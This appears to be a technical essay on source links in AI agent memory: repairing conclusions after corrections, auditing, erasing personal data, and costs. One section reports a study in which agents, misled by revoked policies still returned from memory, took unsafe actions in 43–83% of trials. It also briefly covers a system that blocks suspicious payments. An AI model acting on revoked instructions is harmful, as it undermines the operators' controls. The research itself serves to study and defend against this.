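Chae and colleagues simulated 50 runs of a supply-chain assistant. In each run, the assistant receives 24 source facts one at a time, such as whether an invented port is open or disrupted. Six of the facts are wrong. The assistant answers yes-or-no questions using rules supplied with them, and stores its answers. The first answers each depend on four source facts, and later answers combine earlier ones, in chains of one to five levels. Twenty steps after a fact arrives, the simulation program checks it and corrects it if it is wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna and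 DeepSeek Flash served as the assistant in separate runs.

An outdated conclusion lowered accuracy even after the program had corrected the source fact. On 462 questions, accuracy was 0.907 with the outdated conclusion in memory and 0.996 without it. Replacing it with an unrelated conclusion of the same form gave 0.991, so the harm came from what the outdated conclusion stated, not from the extra text.

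A separate model chose the links by reading each new conclusion, its rule and everything in memory, then listing the items that supported the conclusion. Following these links from a corrected fact reached 68% of its descendants in one-level chains and only about half in five-level chains, but it reached 95–100% of the wrong conclusions at every depth. At five levels, Luna's final answers contained 0.10 errors per run after repairs along these links, compared with 0.04 with complete links and 0.94 without repair. DeepSeek's contained none with either kind of repair.

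The researchers then compared several ways of choosing links on the same stored conclusions, averaging the results over all five depths. Where two figures differ, the first is for Luna and the second for DeepSeek.

| Links from a conclusion to | Share of the true links kept | Share of wrong conclusions reached | Conclusions reworked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every parent that the rule uses | 100% | 100% | 8.2 |
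| Items named by a model | 69% | 98%, 100% | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Parents that agree with the stored answer | 68% | 97%, 100% | 5.7, 5.8 |
| Parents that would change the answer by themselves | 42%, 43% | 83%, 85% | 3.3 |
| Random items | 69% | 66%, 68% | 6.2, 6.3 |

The random links matched the model's in number at each conclusion, and just as many were correct. Following them still missed about a third of the wrong conclusions, so which parents were chosen mattered more than how many. Luna kept more of the true links (78%), but using its links caught no more of the wrong conclusions, and the assistant had to rework almost one more conclusion per run unnecessarily.

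These comparisons replayed stored conclusions. In a further test, the assistant reworked its conclusions during the run, and the program chose new links for each one. The assistant reworked 10.8 conclusions per run with complete links and 6.0 with links named by DeepSeek. Using DeepSeek's links added at most 0.03 errors per run.

### Certificates

The model's links worked because they nearly always contained a certificate, a set of parents whose values guarantee the stored conclusion regardless of the other parents' values. In the "A or B" case with both true, A alone is a certificate, and so is B. De Kleer's labels listed every minimal set of assumptions sufficient for a belief, but repair needs only one sufficient set.

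Suppose the pump company treats a plant closure as confirmed if at least two of four sources report it. The newspaper, the supplier's email and a haulage company report a closure, and the fire service reports none. The agent stores "confirmed". No single source is decisive, because if any one of the three reports changed, two would remain. But any two of the three form a certificate, because they satisfy the rule whatever the other sources report.

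Now the newspaper withdraws its report, and later the supplier withdraws its email. "Confirmed" is still correct after the first withdrawal but not after the second, which leaves only the haulage company's report.

| Recorded links | After the newspaper's correction | After the email's correction |
|---|---|---|
| None, because no single source is decisive | The agent does nothing, and the line is right | The agent does nothing, and the line is wrong |
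| Email and haulage company | The agent does nothing, and the line is right | The agent reworks the line and gets it right |
| Newspaper and email | The agent reworks the line, keeps it, and records the email and haulage company | The agent reworks the line and gets it right |
| All four | The agent reworks the line and keeps it | The agent reworks the line and gets it right |

The first row shows what can happen when a record keeps only the parents that pass a single-fact removal test. In Chae and colleagues' simulation, about one conclusion in five had no decisive parent when the assistant wrote it. The program computed the links from the rules instead of from repeated runs of a model, so all the links were correct and this was the best case for the removal test. Following them still missed 15–17% of the wrong conclusions. A parent that makes no difference when a conclusion is written can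 become decisive after another correction, and by then the agent has no link to follow.

### What the proofs require

Chae and colleagues prove two results. The first concerns rules in which each parent can push the answer in only one direction. "At least two of four" is such a rule, since another positive report can never turn "confirmed" into "not confirmed". "Exactly two of four" isn't, because a third positive report changes the answer back to "not confirmed". The result assumes that every rule is of the first kind, that one source fact changes, and that every stored answer was correct just before the change. If each answer is linked to the parents that agreed with it at that point, following the links from the corrected fact leads to every conclusion whose correct answer changes.

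Suppose a correction changes a conclusion from "yes" to "no". At least one parent that supported "yes" must have stopped supporting it, because any change in a parent that supported "no" could only have favoured "yes". The same argument applies to the parent that changed, and so on back to the corrected fact.

This result describes the links as they stand just before a correction. A program records them earlier, when the agent writes the conclusion, and other corrections may come in between. The second result deals with that, and it also covers rules that aren't one-directional and corrections to several facts at once. It assumes a fixed network of dependencies without loops and fixed rules that always give the same answer for the same inputs, each with a limited set of possible values. It also has three conditions:

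1. The agent correctly computes each conclusion from the parents in its memory.
2. The links recorded with each conclusion contain a certificate.
3. After a correction, the program withdraws everything it can reach along the recorded links. The agent reworks these conclusions from parents to children, using the current values of all the parents in the rule, and records new certificates.

If these conditions hold, each stored conclusion matches what the current source facts imply after every correction. Once the program has corrected every wrong source fact behind a conclusion, the conclusion is true. The proof has two cases. If the program doesn't reach a conclusion, nothing in its certificate has changed, so the certificate still forces the same answer. If it does reach the conclusion, the agent recomputes it from parents that are already right.

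The live runs came close to meeting the conditions. Of more than 4,100 conclusions that the assistant had computed correctly, five had model-chosen links that didn't contain a certificate. By comparison, links to parents that were decisive by themselves contained a certificate about 72% of the time, and random links about 62%. None of the five conclusions led to a missed repair. The repairs missed 16 wrong conclusions, all of which stemmed from Luna misapplying a rule.

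The third condition requires a fuller record than the certificate alone. The program can use the certificate to decide when to rework a conclusion, but the agent then has to consult every parent, including those the certificate leaves out. In the simulation, those parents are listed in the rule. An ordinary memory line comes with no rule, so if the program saved only a certificate, nobody would know what else to reread. When the researchers hid a quarter of the required parents from the assistant, even repair along complete links left about 1.5 to 1.8 errors per run.

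### Rules and texts with little to spare

Keeping fewer links saves work only when some of a conclusion's parents are redundant, and sometimes none are. If the agent stores the total cost of an order, for example, every price in the sum matters, so the only certificate is the full set of prices. Chae and colleagues also tested rules that aren't one-directional, such as "exactly two of four". Under these rules, links to agreeing parents reached only 41–42% of the wrong conclusions. Links named by a model reached 99–100%, but they also led to 84–85% of all descendants. As a result, the agent reworked only about 15% fewer conclusions than with complete links.

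On public data, the advantage nearly disappeared. MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark of agent memory, includes questions that require several lookups in a row, such as finding a company's owner and then the owner's home city. If the owner changes, so does the city, and no other facts lead to the old answer. Between 94% and 100% of the stored intermediate answers that depended on a changed fact also changed. Keeping the outdated ones cut Luna's accuracy from 0.921 to 0.553 on the affected questions in the main test. Repairs along model-chosen links gave the same final accuracy as complete links in seven of eight comparisons and slightly better accuracy in the eighth, but the agent did almost as much work.

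In those comparisons, the links reached only 75–98% of the outdated intermediate answers. Final accuracy didn't drop, perhaps because the model could often find the right answer in the source facts. An agent that relied more on its stored conclusions might do worse.

The largest gap in the evidence is free-form text. Chae and colleagues tested yes-or-no conclusions and single looked-up names, and left narrative summaries to future work. They note that a text with several claims needs the combined certificates of all its claims, so a full paragraph about Supplier A might need nearly everything the model read. Storing claims separately would keep more of the savings but introduce the problems with splitting.

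A looser shortcut is to keep any conclusion that still has one good source. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, use a version of this rule to repair an agent's memory after a failure. They admit that the check is lenient, since it would keep a travel plan that fixes a destination and a budget even if the one good source supports only the destination. When Chae and colleagues applied the rule to their simulation, it repaired nothing, because every conclusion had at least one good source. That test was too harsh, since Wang, Yu and colleagues meant the rule for independent pieces of evidence. In their own tests, the method corrected the immediate answer in 85.3% of cases, against 77.3% for the best alternative. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred in 26.6% of cases, against 12.1% for the alternative, which recomputed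 more.

### A complete history can still mislead an agent

Both sides of this argument assume that the agent stops using a fact once somebody has marked it wrong. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested that assumption on five memory systems in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*. They gave each system an old policy and its replacement, such as a rule that let a single reviewer approve a software release and a later rule that forbade it. They then asked it an ordinary question and passed the results to an agent that had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action. The test covered nine scenarios and nine models.

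No system enforced revocation in every case. When the researchers supplied the two policies as plain text, three of the systems (mem0, langmem and cognee) never marked the first as replaced by the second. Zep often did but didn't pass the mark to the application. Graphiti marked the revoked policy and exposed the mark, but returned the policy anyway. mem0 did the same when the researchers added the mark themselves and switched off its default filter. In those two setups, the revoked policy ranked first in every scenario, and agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Withholding marked records from the agent reduced this to zero.

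The systems kept the history, and in Graphiti's case that history caused the trouble. The source is genuine, as with the outdated hotel booking that Xiong and colleagues describe, so the agent has to check whether a record is still current each time it reads one.

Even that check failed once an agent had written down its own conclusion. Shen and colleagues took runs in which an agent had made the unsafe choice and stored the decision as a new record in Graphiti. The filter removed the revoked policy but not the decision, which carried no mark, and later agents acted unsafely in 72–83% of runs. When Graphiti's own software selected what to save, it kept few of these decisions as current records, and the rate of unsafe actions was 7.5–12.8%. None of the defences in the study follows links from a revoked policy to the decisions based on it. Here, one link from the decision to the policy would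 have let a repair system find the decision, and both MEMOREPAIR and a certificate would supply that link.

### Repair, explanation and audit

A partial record can therefore be enough for repair. The company needs links that contain a certificate, a way to tell which other texts to reread, and a filter that keeps withdrawn lines away from the agent. Sometimes repair needs no history, because the agent can reread the current documents. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared the two approaches on short hospital records, using two small models. When a prescription's strength changed, rereading produced the new value for all 13 patients in an early test, while pipelines that repaired or rebuilt a memory did so for 8 or 9. None of the four main tests in a later confirmatory run was statistically significant, so the comparison doesn't establish that rereading is more accurate, although it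 required less computing on these records.

How much history an explanation needs depends on the question. If the accountant asks why the agent believed that the plant was closed, "because the email and the haulage company both said so" is a good answer, and a certificate provides it. If she asks whether the newspaper article made a difference, she can't find out from the certificate, which may omit the article. A removal test could show whether it did, but the test requires a full record of the brief.

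An auditor usually needs the whole record, because links that support a conclusion leave out the evidence against it. Suppose an auditor is checking whether the agent ignored a warning. The fire service reported no closure, so its report is not part of any certificate for "confirmed". In Chae and colleagues' simulation, the links that DeepSeek named included 95% of the parents that agreed with the stored answer but only 11–12% of those that disagreed with it. This selection helps with repair but omits most of the contrary evidence that an audit needs.

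Auditors also need old versions of facts, including ones the agent should no longer read. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that never changes old versions. Movable tags show which version is current, and ordinary searches skip the rest. This gives auditors the full history without the problem that Shen and colleagues found. But some companies can't keep everything, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, complete logs may be unlawful or more dangerous than useful. It recommends making every gap explicit. For example, a note that the company deleted an email on 1 May is less likely to mislead an auditor than a list of parents from which someone has silently dropped the email.

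The purchasing agent's program could serve all three purposes by saving the identifier of every text in the brief and marking the ones that form a certificate. Repairs would use the marked links, and investigators could open the rest. If the marks were wrong, someone could mark different texts from the full list.

### Erasure

Deleting a person's information is different, because a line can remain true and still reveal it. Suppose Supplier A's sales manager writes that orders will be late because she is in hospital, and later asks the company to delete the email. The agent's memory contains the line "Supplier A's orders are late (port strike, sales manager in hospital)". The strike is enough to establish the delay, so a repair based on certificates could leave the line unchanged, including the detail that she is in hospital.

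Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, proposes a strict rule that if a user deletes a message, the program also deletes everything the model wrote with that message in its context, and everything it then wrote from those texts. This requires a complete record of what the model read, because nobody can rule out that a message in its context influenced what it wrote.

In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) measured what happens with a weaker rule. They planted 35 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, let a small model write memories from them, and then deleted the messages. Their attacker had every file and the current encryption keys. When only the original messages were made unreadable, the attacker could still recover something about 22 of the secrets, because the model had copied it into its summaries. When the program followed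 links to the three most similar texts, the topics of three secrets still leaked. With a larger model and 71 secrets, 13 leaked. When the program treated everything in the model's context as a parent, nothing leaked in either test.

The strict rule erases a memory if any message behind it is deleted, so a few deletions can erase many memories. If a memory is derived from f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. For 100 messages and 1% deleted, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In the experiments, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73–75% of the derived memories when the model read whole sessions and earlier summaries, but only about 4% when it wrote from four messages at a time. So the best way to limit the loss is to show the model less when it writes, rather than to record less of what it saw.

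Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast with invented codes in *AfterDeleteBench*. After they deleted only the original message, one direct question recovered the code from a model's memory in about two thirds of cases. Removing or rebuilding every summary whose recorded lineage included the message reduced this to zero. Their record was complete because they had built the memory themselves. In a real system, a gap in the record could leave a summary in place.

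Even a complete lineage can't guarantee that a secret is gone. For *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote long conversations containing 456 secrets that a reader could also work out from ordinary messages. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. On average, each secret could be worked out from any of 15.7 different minimal sets of messages. Erasure has to break every one of these sets, while repair can rely on just one. After the researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them, models still recovered 85–99% of the secrets from the remaining evidence. When a model chose ten more messages to delete from twenty candidates, 39–76% were still recoverable. Lineage doesn't lead to messages like the contract, the filing or the booking, because they weren't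 derived from the deleted ones.

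## What fact-level provenance costs

Which links the pump company should keep also depends on how much time, computation and storage they take, and researchers disagree widely about that. Ouyang and Hou put the overhead of MemLineage well below the normal variation in how long a model takes to answer. Zep reports that recording links takes few resources compared with the model calls that build a memory. But Chae and colleagues found that a model used far more tokens working out the links than the links later saved. In *Cost-based Selection of Provenance Sketches for Data Skipping* (2025), database researchers rule out keeping a full record for every query because it could take up too much space.

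These estimates mostly cover different work. Some include only saving identifiers the program already has, while others include working out missing links later, usually by having software read or compare the texts. Storing the links, keeping them correct when facts merge or change, and using them in an investigation also take resources. A system may need few resources for one of these tasks and many for another.

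### Writing a link the program already knows

In the supply-chain simulation by Chae and colleagues, saving every known link took 1.8 milliseconds of processor time and 384 bytes per run. Each run stored about ten conclusions with two to four parents each, so its links took up about as much space as a short paragraph of text.

MemLineage does more work per entry because it also signs each one. On a single, otherwise idle processor core, the median time was 214 microseconds (millionths of a second) to write an entry and 82 to verify one, with nearly all the verification time spent on the signature. Retrieving and checking eight entries took 718 microseconds, or about 0.7 milliseconds. Ouyang and Hou compare this with 100 to 1,000 milliseconds for a typical model call. Their timings leave out the extra model call that each write needs if a second model sets the parents' weights.

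One measurement suggests that MemLineage could become slow when the memory is large. The system keeps a log that it uses to prove that an entry was present and that nobody has altered it. Producing a proof took 16.4 microseconds with 16 entries in the log and 298.7 with 256. Ouyang and Hou say this time grows with the logarithm of the log's size. If so, a proof from 256 entries should take about twice as long as one from 16 (log₂ 256 is 8 and log₂ 16 is 4), but it took 18 times as long. If the time kept growing in proportion to the log, a company that added 10,000 entries a day would wait about four seconds per proof after a year. The problem is probably in the implementation, since a program can store the log's intermediate results instead of recomputing them.

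Databases have a harder version of the problem, because one query can read millions of rows in a fraction of a second and every row may need a link. *Smoke* (2018) describes a database engine that records which input rows produced each output row. On four queries from TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, recording added at most 22% to the running time. In separate tests that joined two tables, it added 41% on average, or 23% when the engine was given the expected number of matches in advance and could reserve the right amount of space.

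*ProvSQL* (2025) adds provenance tracking to the PostgreSQL database, recording which rows contributed to each result and how they combined. On 18 custom queries, the relative slowdown stayed nearly constant as the database grew from 1 to 10 gigabytes. Two TPC-H queries with high overhead took less than four times as long as normal. Another, which computes eight totals over the largest table, ran out of memory on a computer with 64 gigabytes once the database passed 2 gigabytes. In one case the slowdown disappeared because tracking happened to make PostgreSQL run the query in a faster way.

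Recording provenance is easier for an agent's program, which may wait several seconds for a model to produce one line and then save a few identifiers. If an agent generates a lot of records, the program can send them in batches to a database on another machine. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes this arrangement for scientific computing, where it reduces interference with the running job.

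### Working out a link that nobody recorded

Chae and colleagues also measured the overhead of having a model name the parents of each conclusion. The savings in the table are relative to repairs that follow every known link. The ranges cover the two models used as the assistant.

| Per simulated run | GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls | 15.3–15.5 | 13.9–14.0 |
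| Tokens used to name the links | about 12,500 | 101,000–102,000 |
| Total waiting time for these calls | 58 seconds | 315–321 seconds |
| Repair tokens saved | 1,460–1,720 | 2,100–2,540 |

Even the cheaper model used at least seven times as many tokens as it saved. Most of DeepSeek's tokens were reasoning, even though the questions were short and yes-or-no. The balance could be better in other settings. Luna's links spared the assistant from reworking about three conclusions per run, so naming the links would have saved as many tokens as it used if reworking each conclusion had taken about 4,000 tokens instead of about 450. A conclusion drawn from a 30-page report could easily take that many to rework, though the model naming its links would also have more to read.

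A program that has the rule behind a conclusion can pick out a certificate without any extra model calls. In the runs where Luna was the assistant, this cut the tokens used for repairs from about 4,700 to 2,000. A company that has complete links and rules therefore has little reason to pay for a model to choose among them, while a company with neither has to compare the cost of the model with the cost of leaving mistakes in the memory.

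LMLineage infers links with less computation because it compares embeddings instead of calling the agent's model. Even so, the times Hou and colleagues report vary greatly.

| Conditions | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations, one graphics processor (GPU) | Window search | 0.93 seconds per turn |
| Ten questions with full web pages, one GPU | Window search | 12.3 seconds per turn |
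| The same ten questions | Line matching | 206 seconds per turn, ranging from 20 to 691 |
| Live agent, no GPU | Window search | 0.11 to 168 seconds per job, median 8.7 |

Line matching is slow because it computes an embedding for every sentence of a web page. With answers from another model, it averaged 355 seconds. Window search needs only one embedding per document for each output sentence, so its time grows with the number of output sentences times the number of documents. This explains the range for the live agent. The 0.11-second job had one sentence and one document, while the 168-second job had 70 sentences and 41 documents. The live agent also ran in a virtual machine that lacked some of the processor's features, and Hou and colleagues estimate the same jobs would take half as long outside it.

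Window search took 0.93 seconds in one GPU test and 12.3 seconds in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though document length is a likely reason. The paper describes the amount of computation as independent of input length, but the method's first step compares every word of a sentence with every word of a document, so a long page should still take longer than a short one.

The agent has to wait for tracing only if the company wants to trace something, such as an account number, before the agent acts. One feature of Hou and colleagues' own software waits up to eight seconds for tracing to finish and does nothing if it takes longer. Without a GPU, tracing often missed that deadline on medium and large briefs.

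### Storage

*Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage* (Zhao and Krishnan, 2024) describes links between individual cells as difficult to store even for the smallest datasets. If each of 1,000 output cells depends on all of 1,000 input cells, there are a million links for 2,000 values. The paper's compression method uses regular patterns in the links, such as every output cell coming from the input cell in the same position. On operations with such patterns, it needs up to 2,000 times less space than other storage formats.

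Provenance sketches save space by recording only which partitions of a table contributed to an answer. Those partitions include every row that mattered and some that didn't, much as a link from a memory line to a whole report includes more than the relevant facts.

A memory line typically has a few parents, so an agent's links don't need much compression. LMLineage keeps them small by storing a passage's position and length in the original document instead of copying the text. This saves space only if the company also keeps the original. The originals and saved briefs take up far more room than the links.

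### Building a memory and keeping it correct

A company that wants source links may replace its memory system with one that has them, such as Graphiti. Replacing the system can cost much more than the links themselves. *MEME* (2026) compares six memory systems on conversations of about 35,000 tokens. The prices below are for building the memory with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The last column is the average accuracy over six kinds of question.

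| System | Input tokens to build | Price to build | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 1,297,000 | $0.55 | 3% |
| Mem0 | 224,000 | $0.10 | 28% |
| One text file that a model edits | 89,000 | $0.04 | 42% |
| Keyword search of the original text | 0 | $0 | 25% |

Graphiti's model calls used 37 times as many input tokens as the conversation contained. With Claude Opus 4.7, the price rose to $12.39, of which about a cent paid for answering the questions. The money pays mainly for a model to extract facts and fit them into a graph, and the price would be about the same if Graphiti saved no source links. But a company that switches to Graphiti to get the links still has to pay it. Graphiti's low accuracy in this test makes the switch harder to justify on other grounds.

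Zep reports that it cut the model costs of building a graph by 40% over six months, and that its own specially trained models are cheaper than frontier models. These are a vendor's claims, and Zep gives no prices or token counts to support them. *MEME* dates from May 2026 and tests the open-source Graphiti with general-purpose models, so the comparison may not reflect all of these savings.

Other memory systems also use many more tokens than their input contains. In *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026), A-Mem used 21.1 times as many tokens as the 100,000-token input, and EverMemOS used 13.0 times as many. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) reports 1.6 to 3.0 million tokens for four systems on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations.

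Maintaining an agent's memory can take more tokens than building it. *Memory Tax* (2026) reports the two separately for systems that used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 60 collections of text. Mem-T, which is trained to manage its own memory, used 54 million tokens to build its memories and 199 million to maintain them. It answered 27.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 26.1% for a simple search that used no tokens for building or maintenance.

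Source links add little work to merging entries. When a program merges "J. Smith" with "John Smith", combining their lists of source identifiers takes almost no time. Most of the computation goes into having a model decide whether they are the same person. If the model wrongly decides that they are, the merged entry has sources for two different people, and somebody has to separate them.

A company can avoid much of this expense by storing the original text unchanged. *EdgeMem* (2026) describes a memory built without any model calls, in 1.8 minutes on a desktop processor. The other systems took between 17 minutes and 10.1 hours of model time, and one of them, A-Mem, made 17,768 calls. Because the memory holds the original text, it is easy to find the source of a retrieved passage. But the agent has to draw its conclusions again each time it needs them, and nobody can trace those conclusions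 unless the program records what was in the brief.

### Looking up links and testing influence

Looking up a stored link takes almost no time. In a test of *Smoke* on a table of ten million rows, finding the rows behind an answer usually took about a millisecond. For some answers, searching the table again took up to 100,000 times as long.

Testing influence takes a lot of compute because every test is another model call. In the experiments in *ContextCite* (2024), 32 removals were enough, so explaining a response took about 32 times as much compute as producing it. A company can run the removals in parallel, and only when somebody asks for an explanation. The same 32 runs can be used to explain every sentence in the response, so explaining a second sentence takes very little extra compute.

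The software company Seekr sells a similar service for agents, described in its documentation page *Context attribution*. The service allows 32 to 256 removals per response and by default sets the number according to the brief's length. Customers can have it remove single sentences, which is more precise, or larger chunks, which is faster. If a request times out, Seekr advises trying again or shortening the brief.

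Exact Shapley values are far more expensive. A brief with 40 facts would need about 1.1 trillion runs (2⁴⁰), which would cost more than a billion dollars at a tenth of a cent per run.

The work a removal test takes also depends on how much of the task the investigator repeats. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends keeping the earlier steps as they were and repeating only the disputed decision with an altered brief. This takes less work than running the whole task again, and the result is easier to interpret because later steps can't change for unrelated reasons. But it misses any effect the fact had through earlier steps.

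If an investigator reran the purchasing agent 80 times with its real tools, Supplier B might receive 80 orders for seals. The tests in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) used imitation tools that return the same results every time and didn't cover real tools with side effects. To rerun its agent safely, the pump company would have to build an imitation ordering system and keep copies of the price lists as they were on 3 February.

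### A budget for the pump company

Suppose the pump company now has agents in every department. Together they write 10,000 derived facts and take 1,000 actions a day, and staff dispute ten of those actions. The other assumptions are:

- A model that infers a fact's parents reads 5,000 tokens. It writes 240 tokens if it answers briefly and 6,400 if it reasons at length, which are about the averages per conclusion for Luna and DeepSeek in Chae and colleagues' runs.
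- A disputed action has a brief of 20,000 tokens and a response of 500.
- To test a disputed action, an investigator chooses two facts and runs the agent 20 times on each of four briefs: the full one, one without each fact, and one without both.
- GPT-5 mini costs $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 costs $5 and $25. *SodaMem* (2026) gave these prices in August. Both models have newer successors, so a company should substitute the rates it pays.

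| Plan | Model cost per day, GPT-5 mini | Model cost per day, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Log every link | $0 | $0 |
| Infer every link, brief answers | $17 | $310 |
| Infer every link, long reasoning | $140 | $1,850 |
| Log every link and test ten disputed actions | $4.80 | $90 |

For example, one run of a disputed action on Opus costs $0.10 for the brief (20,000 tokens at $5 per million) and $0.0125 for the response (500 tokens at $25 per million). Eighty runs for each action cost $9, so ten disputed actions cost $90. Discounts for text that a model has recently read would lower this, since the four briefs are nearly identical.

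At MemLineage's speed, writing 10,000 log entries a day takes about two seconds of processor time. If each link record takes up 1 kilobyte, each saved brief takes up 80 kilobytes, and the day's new source documents take up 200 megabytes, the company stores 290 megabytes a day, or 106 gigabytes a year. At an assumed $0.03 per gigabyte per month, storage would cost about $3 a month by the end of the first year.

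The comparison between inferring links and testing disputed actions is closer than it looks in the table. Any model can infer links, but a removal test has to use the model that took the action. If the agents run on Opus and GPT-5 mini infers the links with brief answers, inferring costs $17 a day and testing costs $90. Testing would be cheaper only if staff disputed fewer than two actions a day. But the accountant couldn't learn from the inferred links whether the closure line changed the order, so a company that needs to know this has to run the test.

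Testing all 1,000 daily actions on Opus, with 32 to 256 removals each, would cost $3,600 to $28,800 a day. Testing one disputed action costs $9, but repeating a whole task of 20 steps with briefs of similar length would raise that to $180.

Starting late is expensive too. After a year without logging, the company would have 3.65 million facts with no recorded parents. Inferring the parents would cost about $6,300 with brief answers from GPT-5 mini and $675,000 with long reasoning from Opus. The results would still be a model's guesses, whereas recording the parents' identifiers from the start would have cost almost nothing.

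### Personal data and erasure

Provenance requires a company to keep material that it might otherwise delete. Supplier A's email contains the sender's name and telephone number. If the company saves the email as a source record, along with every brief that quoted it, those details may exist in dozens of places. Each copy needs access controls and a deletion date.

Shorter retention protects people but limits investigations. If the company deletes saved briefs after 90 days, the accountant can still see in the autumn which email the closure line came from, but nobody can rerun the agent on the original brief. If the company has deleted the email too, she can't check whether it supported the line.

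Privacy laws in many countries let people ask a company to erase their data, under varying conditions. The links make the affected memories easy to find. If one email was in the brief for 200 derived facts, rewriting them all from the remaining sources would cost about 35 cents with GPT-5 mini or $6 with Opus, at the lengths assumed for brief answers. Staff still have to confirm who is asking, decide whether the company must keep any of the material, and search backups and saved briefs. Zep says that customers need their own process for handling, verifying and auditing requests. Someone also has to check the summaries that Zep's deletion tool leaves unchanged.

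Erasing data is especially hard when a log is meant to be permanent. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that writes one line to a text file for every action and never changes a line afterwards. This makes the history easier to trust, but it also makes it hard to remove a name from the file. MemLineage's log partly avoids this problem by storing only fingerprints of the entries and adding a marker when somebody deletes an entry. Even a fingerprint can reveal a short secret such as a door code, because an attacker can compute the fingerprint of every possible code and look for a match. Mixing a random number into each fingerprint prevents this, as long as the company deletes the random number along with the entry.

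### Engineers and reviewers

How much engineering the company needs depends on how its agents were built. The recorder that Souza and colleagues describe works with several common agent frameworks, but developers have to add it to every tool and remember to add it to each new one. *K-Dense BYOK* cites a survey that found no shared scheme for what an agent's record should contain. If the purchasing agent and the production planner come from different vendors, someone may have to write software to translate between their logs.

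*In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes the same choice in data processing. Developers can call a recording function whenever they change a table, which clutters their code, or the system can record changes automatically. One automatic design compares each table before and after an operation, which requires keeping both versions in memory and doing much more computation. MemLineage keeps its log on one machine. A company with copies of its memory on several machines would need a way to keep their logs in agreement, which Ouyang and Hou haven't tested.

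Using the links to block risky actions also adds overhead while the agent runs. On six banking tasks, one version of MemLineage refused suspicious payments and let the model try again. The model often repeated the same request, and the system refused an average of 5.17 calls per task. Another version replaced suspicious payment details with those from a trusted bill and refused only 0.33 calls per task. It completed five of the six tasks, while the version that only refused completed four. This version takes more work to build because someone has to specify which sources the system may trust for each detail.

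Reviewers' time is probably the largest expense, but there is little evidence about it. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, found no study that measured an agent's cost, its reliability and the human effort involved under the same conditions. It also notes that current evaluations don't measure whether a cheaper agent leaves more work for its reviewers.

If a reviewer costs the pump company $60 an hour and spends half an hour on each disputed action, ten disputes a day cost $300, more than three times the price of the removal tests on Opus. Using brief answers from GPT-5 mini to infer every link would pay for itself if it saved reviewers about two minutes per dispute. Using long reasoning from Opus would have to save them more than three hours per dispute to do the same.
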